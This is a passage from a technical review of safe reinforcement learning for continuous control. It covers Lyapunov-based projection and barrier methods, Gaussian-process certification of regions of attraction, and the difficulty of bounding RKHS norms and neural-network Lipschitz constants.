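| HalfCheetah-Safe | A two-legged robot runs forward | Steps with speed above 1 | 200 steps | 50 |
| Point-Circle | A point-shaped robot follows a circle of radius 15 | Steps outside a strip of half-width 2.5 | 65 steps | 7 |
| Point-Gather | A point-shaped robot collects 2 apples among 8 bombs | Bombs collected | 15 steps | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
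| Ant-Gather | A four-legged robot collects 8 apples among 8 bombs | Bombs collected | 500 steps | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

"Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control" tests each projection with both DDPG and PPO, and compares the results with unconstrained DDPG and PPO and with Lagrangian versions of each. It uses the PPO version of parameter projection in place of the original CPO, since the two differ mainly in the line search.

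Over 10 random seeds, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the average constraint cost below the budget and kept it there, while the unconstrained methods exceeded the budget and the Lagrangian methods hovered around it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. The DDPG versions usually learned faster than the PPO versions but controlled the constraint cost less well, which Chow and colleagues attribute to DDPG's use of data from older policies. On Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned a much higher return than the Lyapunov methods but had more violations. With PPO, it matched them on both measures.

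These results are weaker evidence of safety during training than the learning curves suggest. The curves show averages over seeds, and an average can be below the budget even when some individual policies exceed it. Chow and colleagues also searched over settings for every algorithm, including learning rate, batch size and whether to use the safeguard update, and reported the best results. On a physical robot, any violations during that search would also have counted as violations during training.

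### Navigation and the Fetch robot

In the second experiment, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal it could not see, without a map. It received the goal's relative position and 64 noisy distance readings from a lidar with a range of 5 metres, and chose its forward speed and turning rate five times a second. Training took place in a simulated office of 22 by 18 metres, with goals 5 to 10 metres away. The constraint cost of a collision depended on the robot's speed, so brushing a wall used less of the budget than ramming it. The budget was 100, and Chow and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

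Chow and colleagues counted a trip as successful if the robot reached the goal before using up the collision budget. Both Lyapunov methods, here based on DDPG, had higher success rates than unconstrained DDPG and its Lagrangian version, but none of the methods met the constraint. Chow and colleagues say all the algorithms converged too early because of function approximation error and the randomness of the problem. They suggest that a budget of 100 may have been too strict. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* adds that satisfying a constraint in real-world problems usually takes much more training data than maximising the return.

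It is hard to judge how strict the budget was. The appendix defines a step's constraint cost as the robot's speed relative to the goal during a collision, divided by the episode length of 100, so the total over an episode is roughly an average speed. The robot moves at no more than 7 km/h (1.9 metres per second), so the reported figures presumably use a different scale.

The trained policies also ran in a larger simulated building of 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. Success rates fell for every method as the distance grew, but the Lyapunov methods still succeeded most often and had lower constraint costs.

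Finally, the action-projection policy drove a real 150-kilogram Fetch robot through an office with narrow corridors and people walking around. The robot did each of 12 tasks five times, covering 500 metres in total. Chow and colleagues report that it reliably avoided both fixed obstacles and people, and stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

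The robot ran a finished policy that had been trained in simulation. The test therefore shows that the policy can transfer to a real building, but not that learning on the robot would have been safe. No other method ran on the robot for comparison. Even if all 60 trips were independent and collision-free, they would only rule out a collision rate above about 5% with 95% confidence.

### A barrier in place of a projection

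In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Harshit Sikchi, Wenxuan Zhou and David Held kept the Lyapunov constraint but enforced it with a penalty instead of a projection. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the penalty in state x is

−β · log(ε − [Q_D(x,π_θ(x)) − Q_D(x,π_B(x))]),

where β is now a setting that controls caution. The penalty grows without limit as the new policy uses up its allowance in that state.

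The algorithm uses only the gradient of this penalty at the baseline policy, where the difference in square brackets is zero and the gradient is β/ε times the gradient of the constraint cost. The method therefore resembles a Lagrangian method whose multiplier, β/ε, rises automatically as the unused budget shrinks. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 0.05 when the unused budget is 10, and 5 when it is 0.1. A limit on the KL divergence keeps each step small, and a line search checks the Lyapunov constraint before accepting the step. The logarithm requires a positive unused budget, and the printed algorithm has no recovery step for a policy that exceeds the budget.

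Sikchi and colleagues compared their method with CPO, action projection and others on 12 Safety Gym tasks. In each task, a robot had to reach goals or push a box to them, with a constraint budget of 25. They recorded the share of policies during training whose constraint cost exceeded the budget. Each run lasted 20 million steps, with 30,000 steps per update, producing about 670 policies.

The paper also introduces a deliberately simple baseline called BACKTRACK, which ignores the constraint while the current policy is safe and minimises only the constraint cost when it is unsafe. BACKTRACK therefore recovers from unsafe policies as CPO and action projection do, but does not constrain updates while the policy is safe.

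The table averages their results over the eight tasks with wheeled or point-shaped robots. It leaves out the four tasks with a four-legged robot, where no constrained method earned more than 8% of unconstrained PPO's return.

| Method | Unsafe policies, average | Range over the eight tasks | Return, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 53% | 39–61% | 47% |
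| CPO | 55% | 10–89% | 21% |
| Action projection (DDPG version) | 49% | 12–98% | 30% |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 19–94% | 45% |
| Lyapunov barrier | 6% | 0–34% | 38% |

About half of the policies trained with action projection violated the constraint, although the method provably produces no such policies when the quantities it uses are exact. It violated the constraint almost as often as the Lagrangian method, which has no guarantee for intermediate policies. The barrier method violated it much less often and still earned a higher return than action projection.

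Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery alone is enough to explain how close CPO and action projection came to satisfying the constraint. Their results support this only in part. Action projection had fewer unsafe policies than BACKTRACK on six of the eight tasks. On one task, where a car pushes a box among more obstacles, 23% of its policies were unsafe, compared with 79% of BACKTRACK's. The projection seems to reduce violations but also to lower return, since BACKTRACK earned a higher return on six of the eight tasks.

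One suggested reason for the weak results of action projection is that repeated updates are hard to implement exactly. Each safe policy consists of a network and a projection that refers to the previous safe policy, which contains a projection of its own, so an exact implementation would have to store every earlier policy. Policy distillation avoids this, but its errors can make the policy violate the constraint.

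The other reason is sensitivity to errors in the critic. Sikchi and colleagues tested this on a small problem in which a point moved around a plane, and its reward and constraint cost both equalled its distance from the start. As they reduced the number of samples used to train the critic, constraint violations rose quickly for CPO and action projection but much less for the barrier method.

The comparison has weaknesses. The original code for action projection was unavailable, so Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own version. They averaged over only three seeds and tuned β for their method, using different values on a few tasks. They obtained the initial safe policy by training on the constraint cost alone, which could cause harm outside a simulator. On the hardest point-robot task, even this training did not produce a safe policy, and the barrier method had its worst result there, 34%.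 *SCPO* (2023) treats the need for a safe initial policy as a limit on the generality of the whole Lyapunov approach.

### Recent benchmarks

Newer comparisons mostly omit Lyapunov projection methods, so there are no recent violation figures for action projection. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares its method with ten constrained algorithms, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses six. Both include CPO but not action projection or the Lyapunov barrier. The main comparison in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with 10 seeds and a cost limit of 25, covers only methods that learn from the current policy's data, so it excludes the DDPG versions.

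The nearest available evidence is on CPO, a close relative of parameter projection, and it is mixed. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. CPO stayed safe during training and recovered quickly from an unsafe start, while a Lagrangian-type method violated the constraint significantly. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), neither CPO nor PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier eliminated violations, even with a cost limit of zero. With a single small hazard, their violation rates were almost the same as unconstrained PPO's.

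Reported violation figures are much lower for the newer algorithms on similar tasks. The method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* broke the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks over five seeds, with returns close to the best of its competitors. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because Sikchi and colleagues counted policies whose average cost was over budget, not episodes that broke the constraint.

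## Gaussian-process models and the region of attraction

Chow and colleagues' guarantee weakens in practice because a cost critic's error is unknown. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead learn the system's dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction an error bar. They trust a policy only on a level set where a stability Lyapunov function v would decrease under any dynamics within the error bars. The guarantee then depends on whether the error bars are wide enough to contain the true dynamics.

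### Predictions with error bars

The next state is x′ = f(x,a) = h(x,a) + g(x,a), where h is a rough model derived from physics and g is its unknown error. The motion is deterministic and only the measurements are noisy, so the theory does not cover systems with random disturbances, such as wind gusts or slipping wheels.

A Gaussian process treats g as a random function. Its kernel k(z,z′) states how strongly the values of g at two inputs should be related, where each input z is a state-action pair. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²). The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before the values there have little to do with each other. After n measurements y of g, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ at an input z are

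μ(z) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y and σ(z)² = k(z,z) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k.

Here K contains the kernel values between the measured inputs, k on its own contains those between z and the measured inputs, and s is the assumed standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose ℓ = 1, s = 0.1, and a single measurement at z = 0 gives 0.8. The model predicts 0.79 at z = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.48 at z = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At z = 3 the prediction is almost zero and the standard deviation is about 1, nearly the same as without the measurement.

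### What the safety proof assumes

The proof has four premises:

- The dynamics and the policy have known Lipschitz constants L_f and L_π, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each variable.
- The model is well calibrated. For some known factor β, the true next state is within βσ(x,a) of the predicted one, with probability at least 1 − δ for all states, all actions and all rounds of learning at once.
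- Someone supplies the Lyapunov function v, with a Lipschitz constant L_v.
- An initial policy already brings the system to the target from a small set of states.

Since v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, calibration gives an upper bound on its next value:

u_n(x,a) = v(μ(x,a)) + L_v·β·σ(x,a).

The theoretical version of the algorithm keeps the lowest upper bound found in any round so far, so new data never raise it.

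### Checking a whole region from a grid

The program cannot check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues use a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Their Theorem 2 requires

u_n(x,π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv·τ, where L_Δv = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v,

at every grid point in the level set {v ≤ c}. If this holds, the whole level set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

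For the proof, take any state x in the level set and its nearest grid point x̄.

1. The policy's actions in x and x̄ differ by at most L_π·τ, so the two state-action pairs differ by at most (1 + L_π)τ. The values of v at the next states then differ by at most L_v·L_f·(1 + L_π)τ.
2. The values v(x) and v(x̄) differ by at most L_v·τ.
3. The change in v from x is therefore at most L_Δv·τ more than the change from x̄. At x̄, v changes by at most u_n(x̄,π(x̄)) − v(x̄), which is less than −L_Δv·τ, so v falls from x too.

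The convergence argument for stability Lyapunov functions then establishes the region of attraction. The confidence level 1 − δ applies to the whole region because the error bars hold at all states simultaneously.

The theorem as printed has a gap at the edge of the level set, because a state just inside the edge can have its nearest grid point just outside, where the theorem requires no check. Checking all grid points with v up to c + L_v·τ closes this gap.

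### The gap near the target

The test always fails near the target, even if the model is perfect. It requires u_n, the upper bound on the next value of v, to be below v(x) − L_Δv·τ. The next value of v is at least zero, so a valid u_n is too, and the test fails wherever v(x) is no larger than L_Δv·τ.

For example, the policy a = −x halves x at every step in the system x′ = x + 0.5a. With v = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the constants are L_f = 1, L_π = 1 and L_v = 2, so L_Δv = 6. With τ = 0.001, v must fall by more than 0.006 to pass the test. The true drop is 0.75x², so the test fails within 0.089 of the target. If the error bar βσ is 0.02, the upper bound is 0.04 higher and the test fails within 0.25 of the target.

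A finer grid or more data shrinks this interval but doesn't remove it. Using the slope of v around each grid point instead of its maximum slope also helps, and with a perfect model it reduces 0.089 to about 0.009.

The initial safe set has to cover the rest. Outside it, v falls by at least some fixed amount at each step, so after finitely many steps the system enters the set, where the initial policy takes over and brings it to the target. In the example, the initial policy must already be reliable within 0.25 of the target, or there will be states that neither argument covers.

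The paper handles this by building the assumption into the bounds. For state-action pairs in the initial safe set, it starts the upper bound on the next value of v at v(x) − L_Δv·τ. Near the target this number is negative, so it can't be a true upper bound, because v is never negative. It only marks these pairs as assumed safe, although the paper's Corollary 1 treats it as a true bound.

The assumption also applies only to the initial policy. If a new policy is still used near the target, the proof no longer establishes convergence. It shows at most that the system keeps returning to the initial set, and only if the system cannot leave the level set in one step from inside the initial set.

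### Exploring without leaving the region

In each round, the theoretical algorithm searches for the policy and the value of c that give the largest level set passing the test. By Theorem 3, with probability at least 1 − δ, every level set found this way lies inside the true region of attraction of its policy.

The agent then needs data to tighten the error bars, and it may collect this data by taking actions that its policy would not. Each exploratory action must satisfy u_n(x,a) ≤ c, which keeps the next state in the level set, but it does not have to lower v. The current policy can bring the system back from that next state, so it serves as its own backup. Some earlier methods instead required a backup policy known in advance to be safe everywhere.

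In the one-dimensional example, suppose the certified level set is |x| ≤ 0.8, so c = 0.64. At x = 0.5 the policy takes the action −0.5, towards the target. With the same error bar, the agent may explore with any outward action up to 0.55, even though the largest of these raises v from 0.25 to about 0.60.

Among the allowed state-action pairs, the agent measures the one whose next value of v is most uncertain. Theorem 4 makes three claims about this procedure, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

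- The certified level set always lies inside the true region of attraction.
- No exploratory measurement takes the system out of that region.
- After a finite number of measurements n*, the agent has explored at least as much as an ideal explorer that knows the next value of v to within ε at every safe pair. It also never labels a pair safe that an explorer with perfect accuracy could not.

The third claim limits exploration to what the chosen v can certify. A badly shaped v can leave most of the true region unexplored.

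The required number of measurements is also very large. For q state variables, it must satisfy

n*/(β²γ) ≥ C·q·L_v²·(N + 1)/ε².

Here γ is the most information that this many measurements could provide, N is the number of state-action pairs on the grid that one could show to be safe with perfect knowledge, and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²). (L_v² appears in the denominator in the printed theorem, but the steps of the proof put it in the numerator.) With N = 1,000,000, two state variables, L_v = 1, s = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 12 billion. The claim therefore shows that safe exploration is possible in principle, but it does not usefully indicate how much data a robot needs.

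### The pendulum experiment

Finding the largest level set over all policies is intractable, so Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version called SafeLyapunovLearning. Each round has four steps.

1. Adjust the policy by gradient descent to lower its predicted cost, plus a penalty on u_n(x,π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv·τ.
2. Find the largest level set on which the new policy passes the grid test.
3. Choose the most uncertain state-action pair with u_n ≤ c, and use the current policy to drive the system there.
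4. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

If the certified region shrinks after a policy update, the agent can return to the previous policy.

The test system was a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright, with angle and angular velocity as its two state variables. Its motor was too weak to return it upright from beyond a certain angle. The rough model h had too low a mass and no friction, so the controller designed from it pushed too weakly and had a small region of attraction. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and its value function served as v.

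After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial set but still lay within the true region of attraction. The network balanced the pendulum much better than the initial controller, and the paper reports that the pendulum never fell during learning. The experiment used one simulated system and included no comparison with other learning methods.

The experiment differs from the theory in several ways, and only some of them weaken the safety proof.

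| Change from the theory | Effect on the safety proof |
|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | Weakens it: the error bars no longer hold jointly over all states |
| Local Lipschitz constants for v instead of a global one | None, if each constant covers the whole grid cell and every plausible next state |
| Gradient descent instead of an exact search over policies | None, because the grid test comes afterwards |
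| A learned value function as v | None, if it passes the grid test |
| No exploration guarantee | None, but the certified region may stop growing early |
| A network in control inside the initial safe set | Weakens it: the assumption there covers only the initial policy |

The last row comes from *safe learning*, the code released with the paper. This code may differ from the version that produced the published plots. It labels a grid state as initially safe if the initial controller's value function there is at most 0.5% of its maximum. The network then controls the pendulum in those states as well.

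The released code also makes exploration easier than it would be on hardware. It evaluates the true equations of motion at the chosen state and action, without driving the pendulum there or adding noise. Step 3 of the algorithm, where a real system could be damaged, therefore remains untested.

### Confidence at one state and at all states

Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical error bars are conservative and slow down learning. They acknowledge that, with this choice, the decrease condition holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states jointly.

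For a single prediction with normally distributed error, the true value is more than two standard deviations above the predicted mean 2.3% of the time. If the region contained 100 places where the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 90%. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the effective number of independent places is far smaller than the number of grid points, but nobody has calculated it for the pendulum. Per-state confidence is not enough even for a single trajectory, because the bound has to hold at every state along it.

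If g really were a random draw from the Gaussian process, error bars about three times as wide would be enough for a joint guarantee on the grid. The released code uses about three million grid points and tests the region about six times. Dividing a total failure probability of 5% among all these tests, both state variables and both directions of error gives a β of about 6, three times the value used. In the one-dimensional example, tripling the error bar would widen the uncertified interval around the target from 0.25 to 0.41 on each side.

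*Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) also treats the unknown function as random. It derives an error bound that holds at all inputs at once and estimates Lipschitz constants from the Gaussian process itself. But a robot's dynamics are fixed, while the bound's probability is taken over a distribution of possible dynamics, so the guarantee is only as good as the kernel that defines that distribution.

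### The norm of an unknown function

Berkenkamp and colleagues treat g as fixed but unknown, and their probability δ refers only to measurement noise. This approach needs a limit on how irregular g can be. Every kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that can be built from weighted copies of the kernel centred at different inputs. The RKHS norm measures a function's size and roughness together. For a finite sum with weights αᵢ and centres zᵢ, the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ,zⱼ).

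If g has a norm of at most B, a valid β can be calculated. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a formula that can be evaluated directly from the data. When s is below 1, it becomes

β = B + (R/s)·√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R is a bound on the actual noise level. If R = s and δ = 0.05, the second term is at least 2.45 before any data arrive, and it grows with each measurement. By this formula, 2 is too small for a joint 95% guarantee with noisy data, however small B is.

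The 2017 paper uses β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), which relies on an earlier result for Gaussian processes with an assumed noise variance of at least 1. The formula can fail badly when s = 0.001. If g is zero, B is almost zero, and the agent takes one measurement, the prediction at that point is almost exactly the noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. The formula gives a β of about 0.013, so the error bar would cover normally distributed noise only about 1% of the time.

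The pendulum code avoids this problem because its measurements contain no noise. R is then zero, and β = 2 is valid if the norm of the model error is at most 2. The code makes this bound plausible by using information that would not be available for a real robot. It sets the kernel's variances from the difference between the true pendulum's linearized equations and those of the rough model. As a result, the linear part of the error has a norm of at most √3 (about 1.73) for each state variable, so β = 2 suffices if the nonlinear remainder lies in the kernel's function space with a norm of at most 1. The paper does not report the remainder's norm.

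On a real system, B must come from another source. An engineer may know how large a model's error can be and how fast it can change, but these limits do not bound the RKHS norm. With a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 1, a bump of height 0.1 and the same width as the kernel has a norm of 0.1, but narrowing it to 0.7 times that width makes the norm infinite while raising its steepest slope only from 0.06 to 0.09. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that no one can currently derive the norm bound from typical engineering knowledge.

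Measurements cannot give an upper limit on the norm either, because the true function can be rougher between the measured points. Noise-free data give only a lower limit, which is the norm of the smoothest function that fits them.

### How often the error bars fail

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, list the pendulum paper among control studies that choose a constant β ad hoc. They accept that such choices may work in practice, but argue that the theoretical guarantees then no longer hold.

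They measured how often calculated error bars fail, using 50 random functions on the interval from −1 to 1. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements and checked whether the error bars contained the whole function. When the Gaussian process had the right kernel, β was between 4.2 and 5.0 on average and the error bars never failed. (Their formula for β lacks the division by s found in the 2024 version, so these values may be too low as general guidance if s was below 1.)

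They then set the Gaussian process's length-scale to 0.5 when the true value was 0.2, so its prior favored smoother functions than the true ones.

| Promised failure rate δ | Average β | Functions that exceeded the promised rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.88 | 2 of 50 |
| 1% | 4.16 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.1% | 4.41 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.01% | 4.64 | 13 of 50 |

Choosing too smooth a model also reduced the safety factor β, compared with the value calculated using the right kernel. All four values of β were at least about twice the one in the pendulum experiment, yet up to a quarter of the functions had a failure rate above the guaranteed limit. These results depend on how the researchers generated the functions. With a more common method, no function exceeded the limit.

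Assuming too short a length-scale is safer than assuming one that is too long. When the assumed length-scale was 0.2 and the true one 0.5, the error bars never failed. Fiedler and colleagues state that their theorem then holds without change, but the same function's norm can be up to √2.5 ≈ 1.58 times as large under the shorter length-scale here, so the norm bound B has to rise accordingly.

They also derived wider error bars for a kernel that is wrong by a known amount. These never failed in the difficult case, but their average width was about 95. A function with a norm of 2, like the one they plot, never goes beyond ±2, so error bars this wide would be useless for certification.

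Even with the right kernel, a rigorous bound can be very loose. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compared a Gaussian-process bound with the tightest bounds that follow from a norm limit and a hard limit on the noise. In one test with strong noise, the average distance between the upper and lower bounds was 1,090 for the Gaussian process and 20 for the tightest bounds. Doubling the assumed norm limit raised these figures to 2,158 and 24. A cautious guess at the norm can therefore make the Gaussian-process bound much looser, which helps explain why practitioners choose a small β by hand.

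### Attempts to replace the norm bound

Most of the repairs come from safe Bayesian optimization, a related field in which a program tunes a machine's settings and must never try one whose performance falls below a threshold. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, uses the same kind of error bars. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues say that every implementation they know of replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic and so lost the guarantee. In numerical experiments reported in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, using an invalid norm bound led to significant safety violations.

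In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues proposed removing the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes a known Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the noise. If a measurement y at one setting satisfies y − E − L·d ≥ threshold, any setting at distance d from it must be safe. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel can waste measurements but cannot cause harm.

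The same idea would work for a region of attraction, but it would need dense data. In the one-dimensional example, a measurement bounds v at the next state to within L_v(E + L_f·distance), which is 2(E + distance). With E = 0.001, matching the earlier error term of 0.04 requires a measurement within 0.019 of every state-action pair the policy uses. A Gaussian process with a good kernel can reach the same error with far fewer measurements.

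*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that LoSBO's two limits are also unknown in practice, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. But a Lipschitz constant has a physical meaning, such as how much a motor's response can change with its input, so an engineer can more easily justify a value for it than for an RKHS norm.

Another approach is to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because too high a bound makes the algorithm overly cautious and too low a bound can make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety theorem for the complete algorithm. Data alone set no upper limit on the norm, so any such proof needs an assumption about which functions are likely to occur. This assumption may be easier to defend than a specific value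 of B, but it can still be wrong for a particular robot.

Kernel settings such as the length-scale raise a separate problem, because practitioners usually fit them to the same data. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) computes a confidence region for these settings and derives error bars that allow for every value in it. These error bars address the mistake in the length-scale experiment, as long as the chosen family of kernels contains a suitable one.

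### Neural ensembles in place of the Gaussian process

A Gaussian process becomes slow with large data sets, because the time needed to invert K + s²I grows with the cube of the number of measurements. It also needs a kernel that suits the system, which is hard to find when there are many state variables. An ensemble of neural networks is a natural substitute, with the average of their outputs as μ and their spread as σ. Theorem 2 still applies if the ensemble is well calibrated, because its proof does not depend on the model being a Gaussian process.

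The main drawback is that there is no formula for β, because the spread of an ensemble is not a proven bound on the error, as was also the case for cost critics. A designer can choose β by testing on fresh data, but this measures average performance over the states in the test. If the error bars hold for all 300 of 300 independent test transitions, the failure rate on similar transitions is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Theorem 2 requires every bound to hold, and a 1% failure rate across the three million grid points of the pendulum code would still mean about 30,000 wrong bounds.

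The exploration theorem no longer applies either. Its proof uses a limit on how much information a Gaussian process can still gain, which forces the error bars to shrink as data accumulate. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that for general statistical models it is often unclear whether the error bars shrink quickly enough.

An ensemble also leaves the designer without a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. With a squared exponential kernel, if g has a norm of at most B, its Lipschitz constant is at most B/ℓ, so the same assumption gives both β and part of L_f. A neural ensemble provides neither, and its own Lipschitz constant would not help because extending the check from a grid point to nearby states depends on the true dynamics.

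## Lipschitz constants and the size of the grid

The constant L_Δv bounds how quickly the one-step change in v can vary between states. The grid test requires v to fall by a margin of L_Δv·τ at every grid point, so L_Δv determines how many points the program has to check. Setting L_Δv too high makes the grid larger than necessary, and setting it too low can invalidate the proof.

### Where the constant comes from

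In the formula L_Δv = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v, the first term bounds the change in v at the next state, and the last L_v bounds the change at the current state. The 1 is there because the state affects the dynamics directly as well as through the policy's action.

| Constant | What it limits | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| L_v | Change in v per unit change in the state | The largest partial derivative of v in the region |
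| L_π | Change in the action per unit change in the state | The formula or network weights of the policy |
| L_f | Change in the next state per unit change in the state and action | An assumption about the system, or data |

The designer chooses v and π, so anyone can inspect them, but the dynamics are partly unknown. Berkenkamp and colleagues split the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics into L_f = L_h + L_g, where L_h comes from the rough model's equations and L_g from the assumed bound on the norm of the model error.

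Multiplying separate Lipschitz constants gives a valid but loose bound, because each constant is calculated for its own worst case. In the earlier example x′ = x + 0.5a with a = −x and v = x², the formula gives L_Δv = 6. The policy's action cancels half of the state, so the dynamics and policy combined have a constant of only 0.5. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) assumes a single constant for this combination, which would reduce L_Δv to 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3. The actual change in v is −0.75x², whose slope never exceeds 1.5 in magnitude on the interval.

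Shorter time steps increase the waste. If each step were a tenth as long, so that x′ = x + 0.05a, v would fall by only 0.0975x² per step. The formula would still give a constant of 6, so the grid would need 7.7 times as many points. The true constant would shrink in proportion to the decrease, to 0.195, so using it would leave the grid unchanged.

### Counting the points

Suppose the state has q variables, each between −1 and 1. In a square grid with spacing s, a state is at most s/2 from the nearest grid point in each variable, or qs/2 summed over all the variables. Setting this maximum equal to τ gives s = 2τ/q, so the grid has about q/τ points along each axis and (q/τ)^q in total.

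Suppose L_v and L_f both equal 1, and the upper bound on the next value of v is 0.01 below the current value at every grid point. This decrease must be at least L_Δv·τ. If L_π is 1, L_Δv is 3 and τ can be at most 0.0033, but if L_π is 100, L_Δv is 102 and τ can be at most 0.000098.

| State variables | Grid points with L_π = 1 | Grid points with L_π = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, such as a pendulum | 360,000 | 4 × 10⁸ |
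| 4, such as a pole on a cart | 2 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 6, such as a quadrotor in a vertical plane | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²⁸ |

Checking the three grids in the middle column at a million checks per second would take under a second, 24 days and about a million years. The looser policy bound makes the four-variable grid more than a million times larger. The learned model's error bars also reduce the spare decrease. If they halve it, the number of grid points grows by a factor of 2^q.

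A better arrangement of points would not help much. Comparing volumes shows that covering the box to distance τ takes at least q!/τ^q points. The square grid uses about 11 times this minimum for four variables and 65 times for six.

Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this growth but point out that the check need not run in real time, because a robot can keep using an already certified policy until the next check finishes. This makes a 24-day check tolerable in some applications, but a check that takes a million years is still impractical.

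### Multiplying the layers

A neural network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a simple function, the activation, to each entry of the result. The common ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope is always 0 or 1. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a conservative estimate of this kind for their pendulum policy.

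The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two weight matrices, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each have a norm of √2, so the product of their norms is 2. This product would equal the Lipschitz constant only if both neurons could change the output in the same direction at once, but their output weights have opposite signs.

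In deep networks such errors multiply. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trained networks with 20 neurons per layer and only two inputs, so they could search a fine grid for the steepest slope and come close to the true constant. They also tested their own method, SeqLip, which accounts for the fact that consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most.

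| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

If the 10-layer network were a policy and L_v = L_f = 1, using the product instead of the value from the search would make a two-variable grid about a million times larger.

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network. Each neuron can be on or off, and finding the steepest slope can amount to searching through the combinations. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this for every network in time polynomial in its size. This is a worst-case result, so the exact constant can still be computed for many small networks.

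### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, uses the fact that an activation's slope stays between 0 and 1. In the two-neuron example, let the input change by p and the outputs of the two ReLUs change by r₁ and r₂. Each ReLU output moves in the same direction as its input and never further, so r₁(p − r₁) ≥ 0 and r₂(p − r₂) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by r₁ − r₂, and

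p² − (r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁(p − r₁) + 2r₂(p − r₂) + (p − r₁ − r₂)².

No term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. This proves a Lipschitz constant of 1, half the product bound. LipSDP automates such proofs. It finds the multipliers (2 and 2 here) that prove the smallest constant by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably at moderate sizes.

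The method can use one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, or one per neuron plus one for every pair of neurons. The version with pairs is the tightest, but it is not a valid bound because it assumes that the difference between two ReLU outputs behaves like the output of a single ReLU. If the inputs to the two neurons go from (0, −1) to (1, 0), the difference between the inputs stays at 1 while the difference between the outputs rises from 0 to 1, which the assumption rules out. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one multiplier per neuron to avoid such counterexamples.

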